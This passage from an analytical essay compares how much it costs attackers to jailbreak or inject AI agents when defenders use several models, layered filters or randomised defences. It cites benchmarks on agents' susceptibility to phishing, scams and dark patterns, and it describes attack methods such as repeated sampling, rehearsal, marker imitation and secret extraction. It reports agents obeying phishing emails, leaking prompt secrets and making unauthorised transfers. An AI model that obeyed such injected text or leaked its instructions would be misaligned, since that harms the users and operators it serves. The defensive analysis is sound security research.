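| Equally well | $0.80 | $30.20 |

The top row assumes the attacker knows who uses which model. An attacker who doesn't has to send the attack to everyone, which adds 60 cents per success. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the transfer rate between companies' models ranged from zero to over 80%, so real cases could fall almost anywhere in the table.

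Equal shares are also the best case for the defender. If one model family had 70% of the targets, attacking only that family would cost $1.06 or $43.06 per success, not much more than if every target used it.

In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues measured how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise every model in a group. Their software looks for one text that works on as many of the models as possible, removes those it compromises, and repeats the search on the rest. For eight downloadable language models from five developers, it needed an average of 5.4 attacks per harmful request. The minimum may be lower, since a better search might find texts that work on more models at once.

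The researchers then trained all eight models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and the average fell to 4.1. It fell again, to 3.8, after further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. In a less varied group of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, the two rounds of training reduced the average from 3.3 to 1.7.

If the 10,000 targets were spread equally over eight such models and each attack cost $15,000, compromising all eight groups would cost about $162 per success if it took 5.4 attacks and $115 if it took 3.8. If no attack transferred between models, it would cost $240. Using different models therefore raises the attacker's costs, but developers who train on the same rival's output lose some of that protection. Part of the drop from 5.4 to 3.8 attacks came from individual models getting weaker. But in a separate test with ten small models, individual resistance fell by 5.3% while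 the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the group fell by 15%.

### Several models that must all approve

Suppose an agent may act on an email only if two filters both accept it, and each filter misses 5% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only 0.25% of attacks. If they tend to miss the same ones, more attacks get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two filters that miss shares q₁ and q₂ of attacks:

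q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

The correlation ρ is 0 when a miss by one filter doesn't affect the chance of a miss by the other. For two filters with the same miss rate, ρ is 1 when they always miss the same attacks.

| Correlation between the filters' failures | Attacks that get past both | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 138 |
| 0.5 | 2.63% | 38 |
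| 0.8 | 4.05% | 25 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding a second filter roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs, whereas an independent second filter would multiply it by 20. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the attacker needs almost two-thirds fewer attempts than against independent filters.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this with 27 independently written versions of one program in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures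 were independent.

Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which compared 20 versions of a program, reports milder results. Only seven of the 61 faults appeared in similar form in several versions, and most of those were trivial. But some faults affected as many as 14 versions, and both difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification that all the teams had followed.

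Programs can therefore share faults even if nobody copies anyone else's code. Language models have more in common than those programs did, because they share public training data and training methods, and some are trained on each other's answers. They also face attackers who search for inputs that defeat every safeguard at once, while the 27 programs faced only tests.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how interest in N-version programming has revived because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to write. The extra versions are useful only if they fail on different inputs.

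### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for defenders, who want filters that are accurate but don't share mistakes.

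Four other studies measured correlations between models' errors on very different tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) used mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that can interpret images, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used forecasts.

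| Study | Correlation within a family or company | Correlation across families or companies |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (leading models) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chen | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | – | 0.77 |

Using a model from another company lowered the correlation somewhat in two studies and not at all in a third. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so two people checking each other's work may be more independent than two models, at least on tasks like forecasting.

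Pairing a filter with a less capable one can sometimes stop more attacks than pairing it with an equally capable one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between leading models and open-weight ones was only 0.07. At that correlation, a leading model that misses 5% of attacks and an open-weight model that misses 20% would jointly miss 1.6%. Two leading models that each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.42, would jointly miss 2.2%. However, these correlations come from judging answers, and nobody has shown that they hold for attacks.

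Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject items such as computer programs and factual claims. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. That is the correlation between scores that Li and Hai assume the models assign before voting, so it can't be used directly in the formula for yes-or-no decisions. For two filters that each miss 5%, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 between their decisions, and the filters would jointly miss 1.6%. When the same model voted again on the same item, the typical correlation was close to 1, so asking one model three times added almost nothing.

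*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) also found that replacing one of two identical models with a different one reduced the correlation between their failures in all six comparisons. Whether the replacement came from the same company made no consistent difference, but the study tried only one replacement from the same company and one from another.

Some of the apparent benefit of using different models may come from adding a better model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by two different models together found 56.7% of 150 known errors, while two reviews by the weaker model found 42.7%. Two reviews by the stronger model found 52% of a slightly smaller set, and the mixed pair's lead over them was small enough to be due to chance.

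Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Three filters that each miss half of all attacks, with no correlation between any two of them, might all miss the same attack a quarter of the time or never, depending on which attacks each one misses. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. An attacker would look for such cases even though there are few of them.

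### Testing safeguards together

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often real safeguards fail together. They put seven of them around Vicuna-7B, an old open model, and attacked it with an automated search for jailbreaks. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model, which classifies requests and replies as safe or unsafe, reduced this to 3%. Five of the other six made no clear difference on their own, and the sixth reduced the success rate to 65%.

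The researchers then removed the guard and attacked the other six safeguards together. The attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 47% if it had succeeded only on requests where it had beaten all six separately. All seven together let through 2%, about the same as the guard alone. The guard did worse when a language model rewrote the requests instead, letting through 19% of attempts even though this attack made far fewer tries.

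Much of the overlap in what the experiment's safeguards missed came from the requests, because some harmful requests were much easier to get answered than others. Two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Buying a filter from another company wouldn't remove that part of the overlap. These results are for jailbreaks of small, old models, so they are weak evidence about injections against current agents.

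Giving the filters different jobs may work better. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, checks both what the agent reads and what it does. In the browser tests, it reduced the number of successful attempts against Claude Fable 5 from 66 to one, out of 1,100. The tests didn't measure each filter alone, so they don't show how much the filters' failures overlap.

### An attacker who can choose the model

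A jailbreaker who wants an answer usually doesn't care which model provides it. *AI Security Leaderboard* warns that people refused by one model can shop around for another, and the prices it gives for a universal jailbreak differ more than a hundredfold between models. Adding a model to the market doesn't raise the lowest price, even if the model is well defended, and a poorly defended one can reduce it. The main exception is when only the best-defended models can give the answer.

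Attackers can also combine models. Anthropic reports that one group of outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits for known software flaws. They never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got an exploit with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects less capable models could do about as well unaided. If so, the safeguards on the stronger model made little difference to what these attackers could obtain.

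Injectors can't control which model a victim uses, but they can often choose whom to attack. If an attack costs $300 to develop against one of the four model families and $15,000 against any of the others, an attacker who would accept any victim will target the first family, at $2.60 per success, and ignore the rest. Users of the other three families are safer, but the average cost across all four doesn't affect what this attacker pays.

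A single product can also use more than one model. With Fable 5.1, for example, the older Opus 4.8 takes over blocked requests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that went to Opus 4.8 (0.06%) and four of the 5,471 that stayed with Fable 5.1 (0.07%). Anthropic concludes that the substitution did not weaken resistance to attacks on this benchmark.

This is a poor test of whether different models help. Both models come from one company and probably share much of their training, so they differ less than two companies' models might. Only one attack succeeded against the older model, so the true success rate against it could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.3%. Each attack also went to only one of the two models in a given run, so we can't tell from equal success rates whether the models fail on the same attacks. Two models could each fail on 0.07% of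 attacks and never fail on the same one.

In the coding tests, by contrast, the later version of Shade succeeded in about 90% of the runs that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This gap probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because Gray Swan had trained Shade on earlier Claude models and the filter may have sent the more effective attacks to Opus 4.8. Even so, two models from one company can differ greatly in how well they resist the same attacker. It also matters what triggers the switch between models. Here it was the content of the request, so an attack could reach the weaker model without having to beat the stronger one.

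### What the defender pays

Requiring several approvals blocks more legitimate work than requiring one. If two filters each wrongly block 2% of ordinary emails, together they block almost 4% when their mistakes are independent and about 3% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Filters whose mistakes overlap therefore block fewer legitimate emails, but they also stop fewer attacks.

A defender can reduce false alarms by requiring fewer approvals. Suppose three independent filters each miss 5% of attacks and wrongly block 2% of ordinary emails. If all three must approve an email, one attack in 8,000 gets through and 5.9% of ordinary emails are blocked. If two approvals are enough, one attack in 138 gets through and 0.1% of ordinary emails are blocked. Li and Hai compared such voting rules on real votes. Choosing the rule according to how serious each kind of mistake is reduced losses,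 compared with a simple majority, by about 13% when the calculation treated the models as independent and by about 16% when it allowed for correlation.

Combining safeguards can also cause false alarms that none of them would cause alone. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards separately, 60% of harmless requests triggered a refusal from at least one of them. The combined system refused 83%. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, it refused 398.

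Using a different model for each department also gives an attacker more ways in. Suppose a company has four agents, and a certain attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one. If the agents are identical and always fail together, the attacker has a 5% chance of compromising all four. If they fail independently, the attacker has a 19% chance of compromising at least one but only about one chance in 160,000 of compromising them all. The expected number of compromised agents is the same in both cases. Using different models is a good choice for a company that can survive the loss of one agent, but a bad one if a single compromised agent can reach everything worth stealing.

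Finally, somebody has to secure each model, test it after every update and repair it after an attack. If a fixed security budget can raise the cost of an attack on one model to $15,000, dividing that budget among four models might raise it to only $3,750 for each. With 2,500 targets per model, and if an attack on one model didn't work on the others, each success would cost $30.20, the same as when all 10,000 targets used one well-defended model.

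## Whether randomness raises the attacker's cost

A defender who runs only one model can still vary its setup at random. According to the second half of the fifth premise, this doesn't restore the attacker's cost either. Whether that is right depends on what varies. Random token selection hides nothing the attacker needs, and it gives a failed attack another chance. A randomised defence varies something the attacker would have to know or predict, such as where code sits in a computer's memory or which markers surround an email in an agent's prompt.

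### Ordinary randomness helps the attacker

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Beyer, Scholten and colleagues ran five existing jailbreak methods and collected many replies to each prompt instead of one. One round of improving a prompt took 35 to 392 times as much computation as collecting one more reply. Shifting computation from improving prompts to collecting replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, or reduced the computation needed for the same success rate by a factor of up to 100.

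Getting more replies per request also changed which model looked safer. With one reply per request, an attack succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies per request, the same attack succeeded on 87% of requests to Gemma and 79% of requests to Llama. Both are small open models, and larger ones may behave differently.

Some models eventually comply with a harmful request when it is repeated, even without any attack text. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 65% of plain harmful requests at least once in 1,000 replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that about 42% of 50 requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, based on the author's informal reading of the replies.

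### Lowering the temperature

Operators control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the software draws each token with the probability the model assigns it. At any other temperature T above 0, it raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token.

In the earlier example, a suspicious email has a 3% chance at temperature 1 of getting a reply that begins to carry out the hidden instruction. The odds against the attacker are about 32 to 1. At temperature 0.5, they rise to more than 1,000 to 1, and the chance falls to 0.1%. But a better-written email with a 60% chance at temperature 1 has a 69% chance at 0.5. At temperature 0, the chances are 0% for the first email and 100% for the second.

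A low temperature removes successes that depend on lucky sampling, and a text that works once will nearly always work again on an identical setup. This helps an attacker who has rehearsed on such a setup. An attacker who hasn't rehearsed can still get varied responses by rewording the text.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much temperature changes a model's decision to refuse. Four open models each responded to 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures. The decision changed between runs for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0, depending on the model, and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic cause some changes even at temperature 0, and some apparent changes were errors by the judge model.

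The models were more consistent at low temperature but no safer. They complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of replies, perhaps because more replies were incoherent. But Beyer and colleagues found that repeated plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B succeeded most often near temperature 1 and less often at lower or higher temperatures, so a low temperature did help against an attacker who kept repeating a request.

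Randomness does little against stronger attacks. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports that three attacks on models trained to reason about safety worked about equally well at every sampling temperature from 0 to 1.6. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that when models played different personas, a higher temperature narrowed the differences in their vulnerability to one type of attack and widened them for another.

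### Searching for a secret address

The best-studied randomised defence is address randomisation, which protects ordinary programs. An attacker can take over a program by making it jump to code already in the computer's memory, but needs the code's address to do this. Address randomisation puts the code at a different address each time the program starts. Like the scrambling that Microsoft announced for Windows Vista, it makes copies of the same program differ.

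*On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) tested PaX, a version of this defence, on a Linux web server. On the 32-bit computers of the time, the address the attacker needed had 16 random bits, or 65,536 possible values. A wrong guess crashed only the process handling that request, and the server started a new one with the same layout, so the attacker could rule out each failed guess. The attack took an average of 216 seconds over ten trials.

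If a secret has N equally likely values and stays fixed, the right one is equally likely to come at any point in the search. The average number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2,

or about 32,768 for 16 bits. If the secret changes after every guess, the attacker can't cross anything off. Each guess then succeeds with chance 1/N, and the average is N guesses, or 65,536. Constant change therefore only doubles the work, which is as much as one extra bit would do. Its main value is against leaks, since a secret that an attacker has learned some other way soon stops being useful.

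Making the secret longer slows the attack far more. Shacham and colleagues estimated that finding a 20-bit secret would take 16 times as long as finding a 16-bit one, but still only about an hour. A 64-bit computer can offer at least 40 bits. At the speed of the original attack, finding a 40-bit secret would take about 115 years on average and send some 110 terabytes of data to the server. Shacham and colleagues ruled out such a search because somebody would notice it.

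Monitoring alone was much weaker. If software shuts the server down after ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and find a 16-bit secret in two and a half days on average. If it shuts the server down after one crash, anybody can take the service offline at will. An agent that stopped work after every suspicious email would have the same problem. With a 40-bit secret, nine guesses a minute would take over 100,000 years, so even a monitor with the ten-crash limit is enough.

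Address randomisation is still widely used. *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems* (Marco Gisbert, 2016) called it one of the most effective defences against this class of attack, but criticised how Linux and PaX had implemented it.

### Attacks that work whatever the defender draws

A large secret stops an attacker only if the attack fails without it. If an attacker makes a program jump to the wrong address, for example, the program nearly always crashes. Attacks on systems that learn from data are less likely to fail without the secret, as researchers found with image classifiers, which small changes to a picture can fool. Some defences randomly altered each picture before it was classified, so that a change designed for the original might no longer work.

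Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked such defences by searching for changes that work on average. The attacker doesn't need to know which alteration the defender will draw. It is enough to sample many possible alterations, t₁ to tₘ, and look for the input x with the highest average score:

(f(t₁(x)) + … + f(tₘ(x)))/m,

where f measures how close the attack comes to succeeding. Suppose the defender picks one of four alterations at random. An attack that always works under one of them and never under the others succeeds 25% of the time, however well it suits that one. An attack that works 80% of the time under each succeeds 80% of the time, and the attacker can find it without ever predicting a draw.

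Many randomised defences looked strong because their noise disrupted the automated search for attacks, not because good attacks were rare. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that a popular five-point test for this mistake could miss it.

Randomised smoothing uses noise more carefully. It classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by enough, one can prove, with a small chance of error, that no alteration to the picture below a certain size would change the answer. The guarantee doesn't cover larger alterations.

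SmoothLLM (2023) adapted the method to defend against jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the replies are harmful. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) lists five other language-model defences inspired by the same method and proposes another that adds noise to the model's numerical representation of the text.

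SmoothLLM's guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. On two old 7-billion-parameter models, the jailbreaks' success rate fell quickly as more characters changed but did not reach zero. Their fitted curves for Llama 2 level off at 1.3% and 4.3% in two settings. They replaced the assumption with a measured chance of failure, but their guarantee still covers only attackers who don't adapt to the random changes.

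The evidence for SmoothLLM comes from one of its inventors. Robey (2025), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that it cut the success rate of a gradient-based attack to below 1%, and that a version of the attack adapted to SmoothLLM did no better. That attack adds strings of odd characters, which random changes easily disrupt, but a jailbreak in ordinary sentences can survive a few misspellings. Nasr and colleagues, who did not test SmoothLLM, consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that rewrite the text instead. The failure of one adapted gradient-based attack is therefore weak evidence that no adapted attack would work.

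### What a majority vote does

Voting needs no secret. Suppose an agent's software runs the model five times on the same email and acts only if at least three runs agree. If the attack succeeds in each run with chance p, independently of the others, it wins the vote with chance

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Success in a single run | Success after a vote of five | Average attempts per success, without the vote | With the vote |
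|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.008% | 50 | about 12,900 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 10 | 117 |
| 30% | 16% | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 84% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

With voting, an attack that works one time in ten needs almost 12 times as many attempts to succeed, while one that works 70% of the time needs slightly fewer. Like a low temperature, voting makes the model's rare behavior rarer and its usual behavior more common, so the attacker has to find a reliable attack instead of retrying a weak one.

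Anyone who can rehearse an attack can check its reliability for $4, the price of 20 practice runs at the 20 cents per run assumed earlier. In those runs, an attack that works 10% of the time would succeed about twice, and one that works 70% of the time about 14 times. Writing the 70% attack may cost far more than testing it, but the vote makes an attack that reliable necessary.

The table applies to one text in one situation, not to an average across scenarios. If an attack averages 10% because it always works in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest, voting changes nothing. Li and Hai found that a model nearly always votes the same way when asked again, which suggests that such cases are common.

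*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives a small real example, using a detector that flags proposals to online organisations when a proposal's description doesn't match what its code would do. One pass caught 93.2% of malicious proposals, and a vote of three passes caught 97.7%, a gain of two borderline proposals. Votes of five or seven caught no more, although each pass added 1.6 cents to the cost. The proposals were fixed examples, so the test didn't include an attacker searching for one that the detector would reliably miss.

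The software also needs a rule for when two runs agree. *SMSR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memories, compared two ways of counting votes. When the software chose the most common wording, the attack succeeded in 93.3% of 15 trials, because the manipulated runs all gave the same false answer while the unmanipulated runs gave differently worded versions of "I don't know", which were counted separately. When the software first reduced each reply to a verdict, the attack succeeded in 13.3% of the same trials, but in 37.8% of a larger set of 450.

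### Secret markers and keys

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) describes software that puts a pair of markers around outside text and instructs the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker who knows the markers could imitate them, so the software picks a pair at random from a list of 84 for each request.

If the list has n pairs, and an attack with the wrong markers still works with chance w, an attacker who knows the list succeeds with chance

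1/n + w(n − 1)/n.

With w = 5%, an attack attempt succeeds 6.1% of the time against a list of 84 pairs and 5.0% of the time against a list of a million. No list can bring the rate below w. At 5% per attempt, an attacker who can keep trying is more likely than not to succeed by the 14th attempt. In tests with 1,200 fixed attack texts, the success rate ranged from 1.8% on GPT-3.5 to 8.2% on Llama 3.

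*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaced the list with a new marker for every request. Each marker contains 96 unpredictable bits, too many to guess, and takes almost no time to create. One attack still succeeded in 38 of 100 attempts on each of two models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models obeyed the attacker's text even though the attacker could not have known the markers.

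That attack had succeeded 88% of the time on Llama and 45% on DeepSeek with the old list. The difference between the lists on DeepSeek could be chance. The large drop on Llama is weak evidence that unpredictability helps, because the attack was a fixed text that made no use of the markers in either test. The form of the new markers may have mattered more than their unpredictability. Wang and colleagues had already found that long markers with explicit labels worked best.

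Using a new marker for each request was more clearly useful after a leak. The model repeated its marker every time an attack asked for it, but the leaked marker was useless against the next request, which had a new one. Other instructions in the prompt may stay the same between requests, and *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) points out that random markers don't stop a model from disclosing those instructions.

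One problem is that language models don't read markers as strictly as ordinary programs do. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models with outside text that imitated the punctuation separating trusted from untrusted data. Inexact imitations, which an ordinary program would have rejected, fooled the models 31% to 43% of the time in one common data format. An attacker may therefore need only something that resembles the secret.

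Other defences use a secret to detect attacks. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes a detector that must repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the detector doesn't return the key, the software flags the text as containing an injection. In its tests, the paper treated the attacker's ignorance of the key as the main obstacle to an adaptive attack.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that hiding the key from the attacker gives little protection, because the key sits in the same prompt as the attacker's text. In their worst case for the defender, detectors of this kind caught only 1.5% of attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past DataSentinel in every case they tried.

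Another defence, MELON, compares an agent's actions on the user's real request with its actions on a hidden substitute request. An automated search for attacks succeeded against it in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge. Keeping the defence secret helped somewhat, but most attacks still succeeded.

Many newer defences haven't been tested against attackers who adapt to them. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes rewriting each prompt by a hidden rule, reports results only for fixed attacks and doesn't claim to withstand an attacker who knows the rule. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that defences which keep changing an agent's settings were the least explored type, at 5.4% of the work it classified. It warns that these defences can make agents unreliable.

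### When randomness is worth having

Suppose random variation cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 5% per attempt. The benefit depends on how often the attacker can try.

| Attacker's position | Chance of success without the variation | With the variation |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 5% |
| Repeated attempts, with a 10% chance that a failure ends the attack | 91% | 34% |
| 100 attempts without detection | almost 100% | 99% |

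Randomness therefore helps most against an injector who can send only one email, and least against a jailbreaker who can retry unnoticed. It also makes detection more expensive for the attacker. If the attacker loses a $20 account each time they are caught, but can open another and continue, the losses in the middle row rise from $2 to $38 per success.

An attacker who can rehearse on a private copy can undo much of the protection from randomness by finding a text that works under most of the defender's draws. Rehearsal doesn't help against a large secret that the attack requires, because the private copy has a different one. Few defences that rely on a language model make the secret a requirement, since the model can obey the attacker without it or give it away. Ordinary software enforces such requirements more strictly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*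 (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models' prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret, the first two within ten rounds. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Because it checks only replies, such a filter wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from deleting files.

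## People and agents compared in three situations

Most of the attacks on agents described so far were injections, which have no close equivalent for people. A fair comparison has to test agents and people with the same kind of deception. Four benchmarks from 2026 do this for agents, using the dishonest emails, fake websites and invented emergencies that con artists use on people.

### Agents facing ordinary deception

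In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six email agents. Each agent read an email and chose an action, such as reporting it, archiving it, clicking a link or drafting a reply. All six dealt safely with every phishing email from public collections and obeyed none of them. But these collections mostly date from the 2000s, and the models may have seen them in training.

The researchers then had one language model write new phishing emails and a second revise the first model's instructions based on how the target agent responded. The emails could contain dishonest requests but no commands to override the agent's instructions. The second model also rejected any version of the first model's instructions that produced unrealistic emails.

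| Agent | Refined emails handled safely | Refined emails obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Grok-4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |

The two columns needn't add up to 100%, because a harmless reply counts as neither. A perfect record on existing phishing did not predict how an agent would handle messages refined against it. Each result is based on only 11 or 12 phishing emails, so Qwen's 83% means ten emails out of 12. Sonnet 5's score is better supported than Gemini's, because Sonnet also safely handled every email refined against the other five agents.

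Tan and colleagues also wrote one general set of phishing instructions and tested the resulting emails on nine more agents. Four of them, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen-Max, handled fewer than 10% of the emails safely and obeyed more than 45%. The other five obeyed at most one email in 11, but some of that safety came from treating emails as suspicious indiscriminately. GPT-5.6 obeyed none of the phishing emails but also reported five of the nine legitimate ones.

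*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against longer cons, using 320 scripted scams, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-5.4 plays the con artist and sends messages to an agent that controls simulated payment, shopping and other apps. The con artist usually asks for something small before something large. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised transfer or leaks sensitive information. In Chinese, success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B. In the English tests, which didn't include GPT-6, the rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

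The agents checked fewer than a third of the claims they could have checked. Attacks succeeded much more often in the harder tasks, where the agent could not reach anyone to confirm the attacker's story. Adding a safety warning to GPT-5.4's instructions cut the attack success rate from 18.1% to 0.6%, but it also raised the share of legitimate requests GPT-5.4 refused from 45% to 55%.

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put deceptive pop-ups and form fields on web pages, an attack they call AgentBait. It succeeded 67.5% of the time across 500 tasks, such as filling in a survey or booking a trip. The rate was somewhat lower on copies of real websites, mainly because the agents got lost on the more complicated pages. All five agent programs ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence about the best current agents.

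*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes SCAM, a set of 30 workplace scenarios from 1Password, which sells a password manager. Eight models scored between 35% and 92% for safety. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, typed a real password into a fake login page and only then warned the user that the address looked false. All eight models scored between 95% and 99% when their instructions included 1,200 words of general security advice.

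That is a far larger effect than training had on the hospital employees in Ho's study, whose failure rate fell by 1.7 percentage points. But 1Password wrote both the advice and the scenarios, and no attacker adapted to the advice. The score also counts failures that involve no deception. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to forward some notes that happen to contain passwords, and every model failed it without the advice.

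These results don't show how people would have done. Tan and colleagues recruited no human participants, and the attack success rates for SEA and AgentBait were measured on models. Meller cites a survey in which 61% of Americans had fallen victim to phishing, but a lifetime figure can't be compared with a score on 30 tasks.

### The same lures for people and agents

Human results from other studies don't fill the gap well, because the test conditions differ. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human failure rates of 9% to 20% in phishing simulations with email agents that failed more than 97% of the time. But the people and the agents received different emails, and the 97% comes from instructions chosen to make the agent fail. When reviewers asked for a human baseline in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), the researchers declined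 to use one from earlier studies of people, because those studies had different designs and scenarios.

Two studies directly compared people and agents on dark patterns, which are website designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, such as a box already ticked for expensive delivery. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) gave people and six agents the same tasks on 600 purpose-built pages and 100 saved copies of real ones. *SusBench* (2025) added dark patterns to live shopping and service sites and tested 29 people and five agents.

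| Test | People who fell for the design | Agents that did |
|---|---|---|
| DECEPTICON, purpose-built pages | 31% | 60–79% |
| DECEPTICON, real pages | 33% | 55–71% |
| SusBench | 33% | 32–38% |

The studies found similar results for people but different results for agents. GPT-5 fell for 71% of the purpose-built designs in DECEPTICON and 32% of the designs in SusBench. Fake signs of popularity fooled every agent tested in DECEPTICON at least 60% of the time, but fooled agents in SusBench only about 7% of the time. The studies used different designs and different programs to connect the models to the browser.

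DECEPTICON's purpose-built pages may be slightly unfair to agents, because the researchers made them harder using an agent's attempts. But the gap between agents and people was nearly as large on real pages. SusBench's volunteers were young, well educated and regular online shoppers, so they may have done better than most people would. On this evidence, agents are between one and two and a half times as easy to fool as people. Both studies tested dark patterns rather than phishing, and neither allowed an attacker to revise the lure.

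### A mass campaign

Suppose a criminal sends the same deceptive email to a million inboxes and needs each victim to do something dangerous, such as give up a password. Whether it costs the criminal less to attack people or agents depends mostly on how many recipients have an agent that the email works on.

Let h be the share of people who fall for the email, a the share of recipients whose email is read by the kind of agent the attack was built for, and r the share of attacks such an agent obeys. If sending an email costs the same either way and only the attack on agents has a development cost F, agents are cheaper per success when

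a × r > h × (1 + F/(Nc)).

The best measured value for h is 4.14%, the share of test emails on which employees in Lain's study did something dangerous. The values of r in the table are also measured. The other figures are assumptions: a million delivered emails (N), one cent per delivered email (c), and $300 or $15,000 to develop the attack. With these figures, deceiving a person costs 24 cents.

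| Attacks the agent obeys | Cost per success if 10% of recipients have the agent | Share of recipients at which agents become cheaper than people |
|---|---|---|
| 83% (Qwen3.7-Plus, refined emails) | $0.12–$0.30 | 5–12% |
| 45% (weaker agents, general instructions) | $0.23–$0.55 | 9–23% |
| 9% (GPT-5.4, refined emails) | $1.13–$2.75 | 47%, or never |
| 0.07% (Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan injections) | $147–$357 | never |

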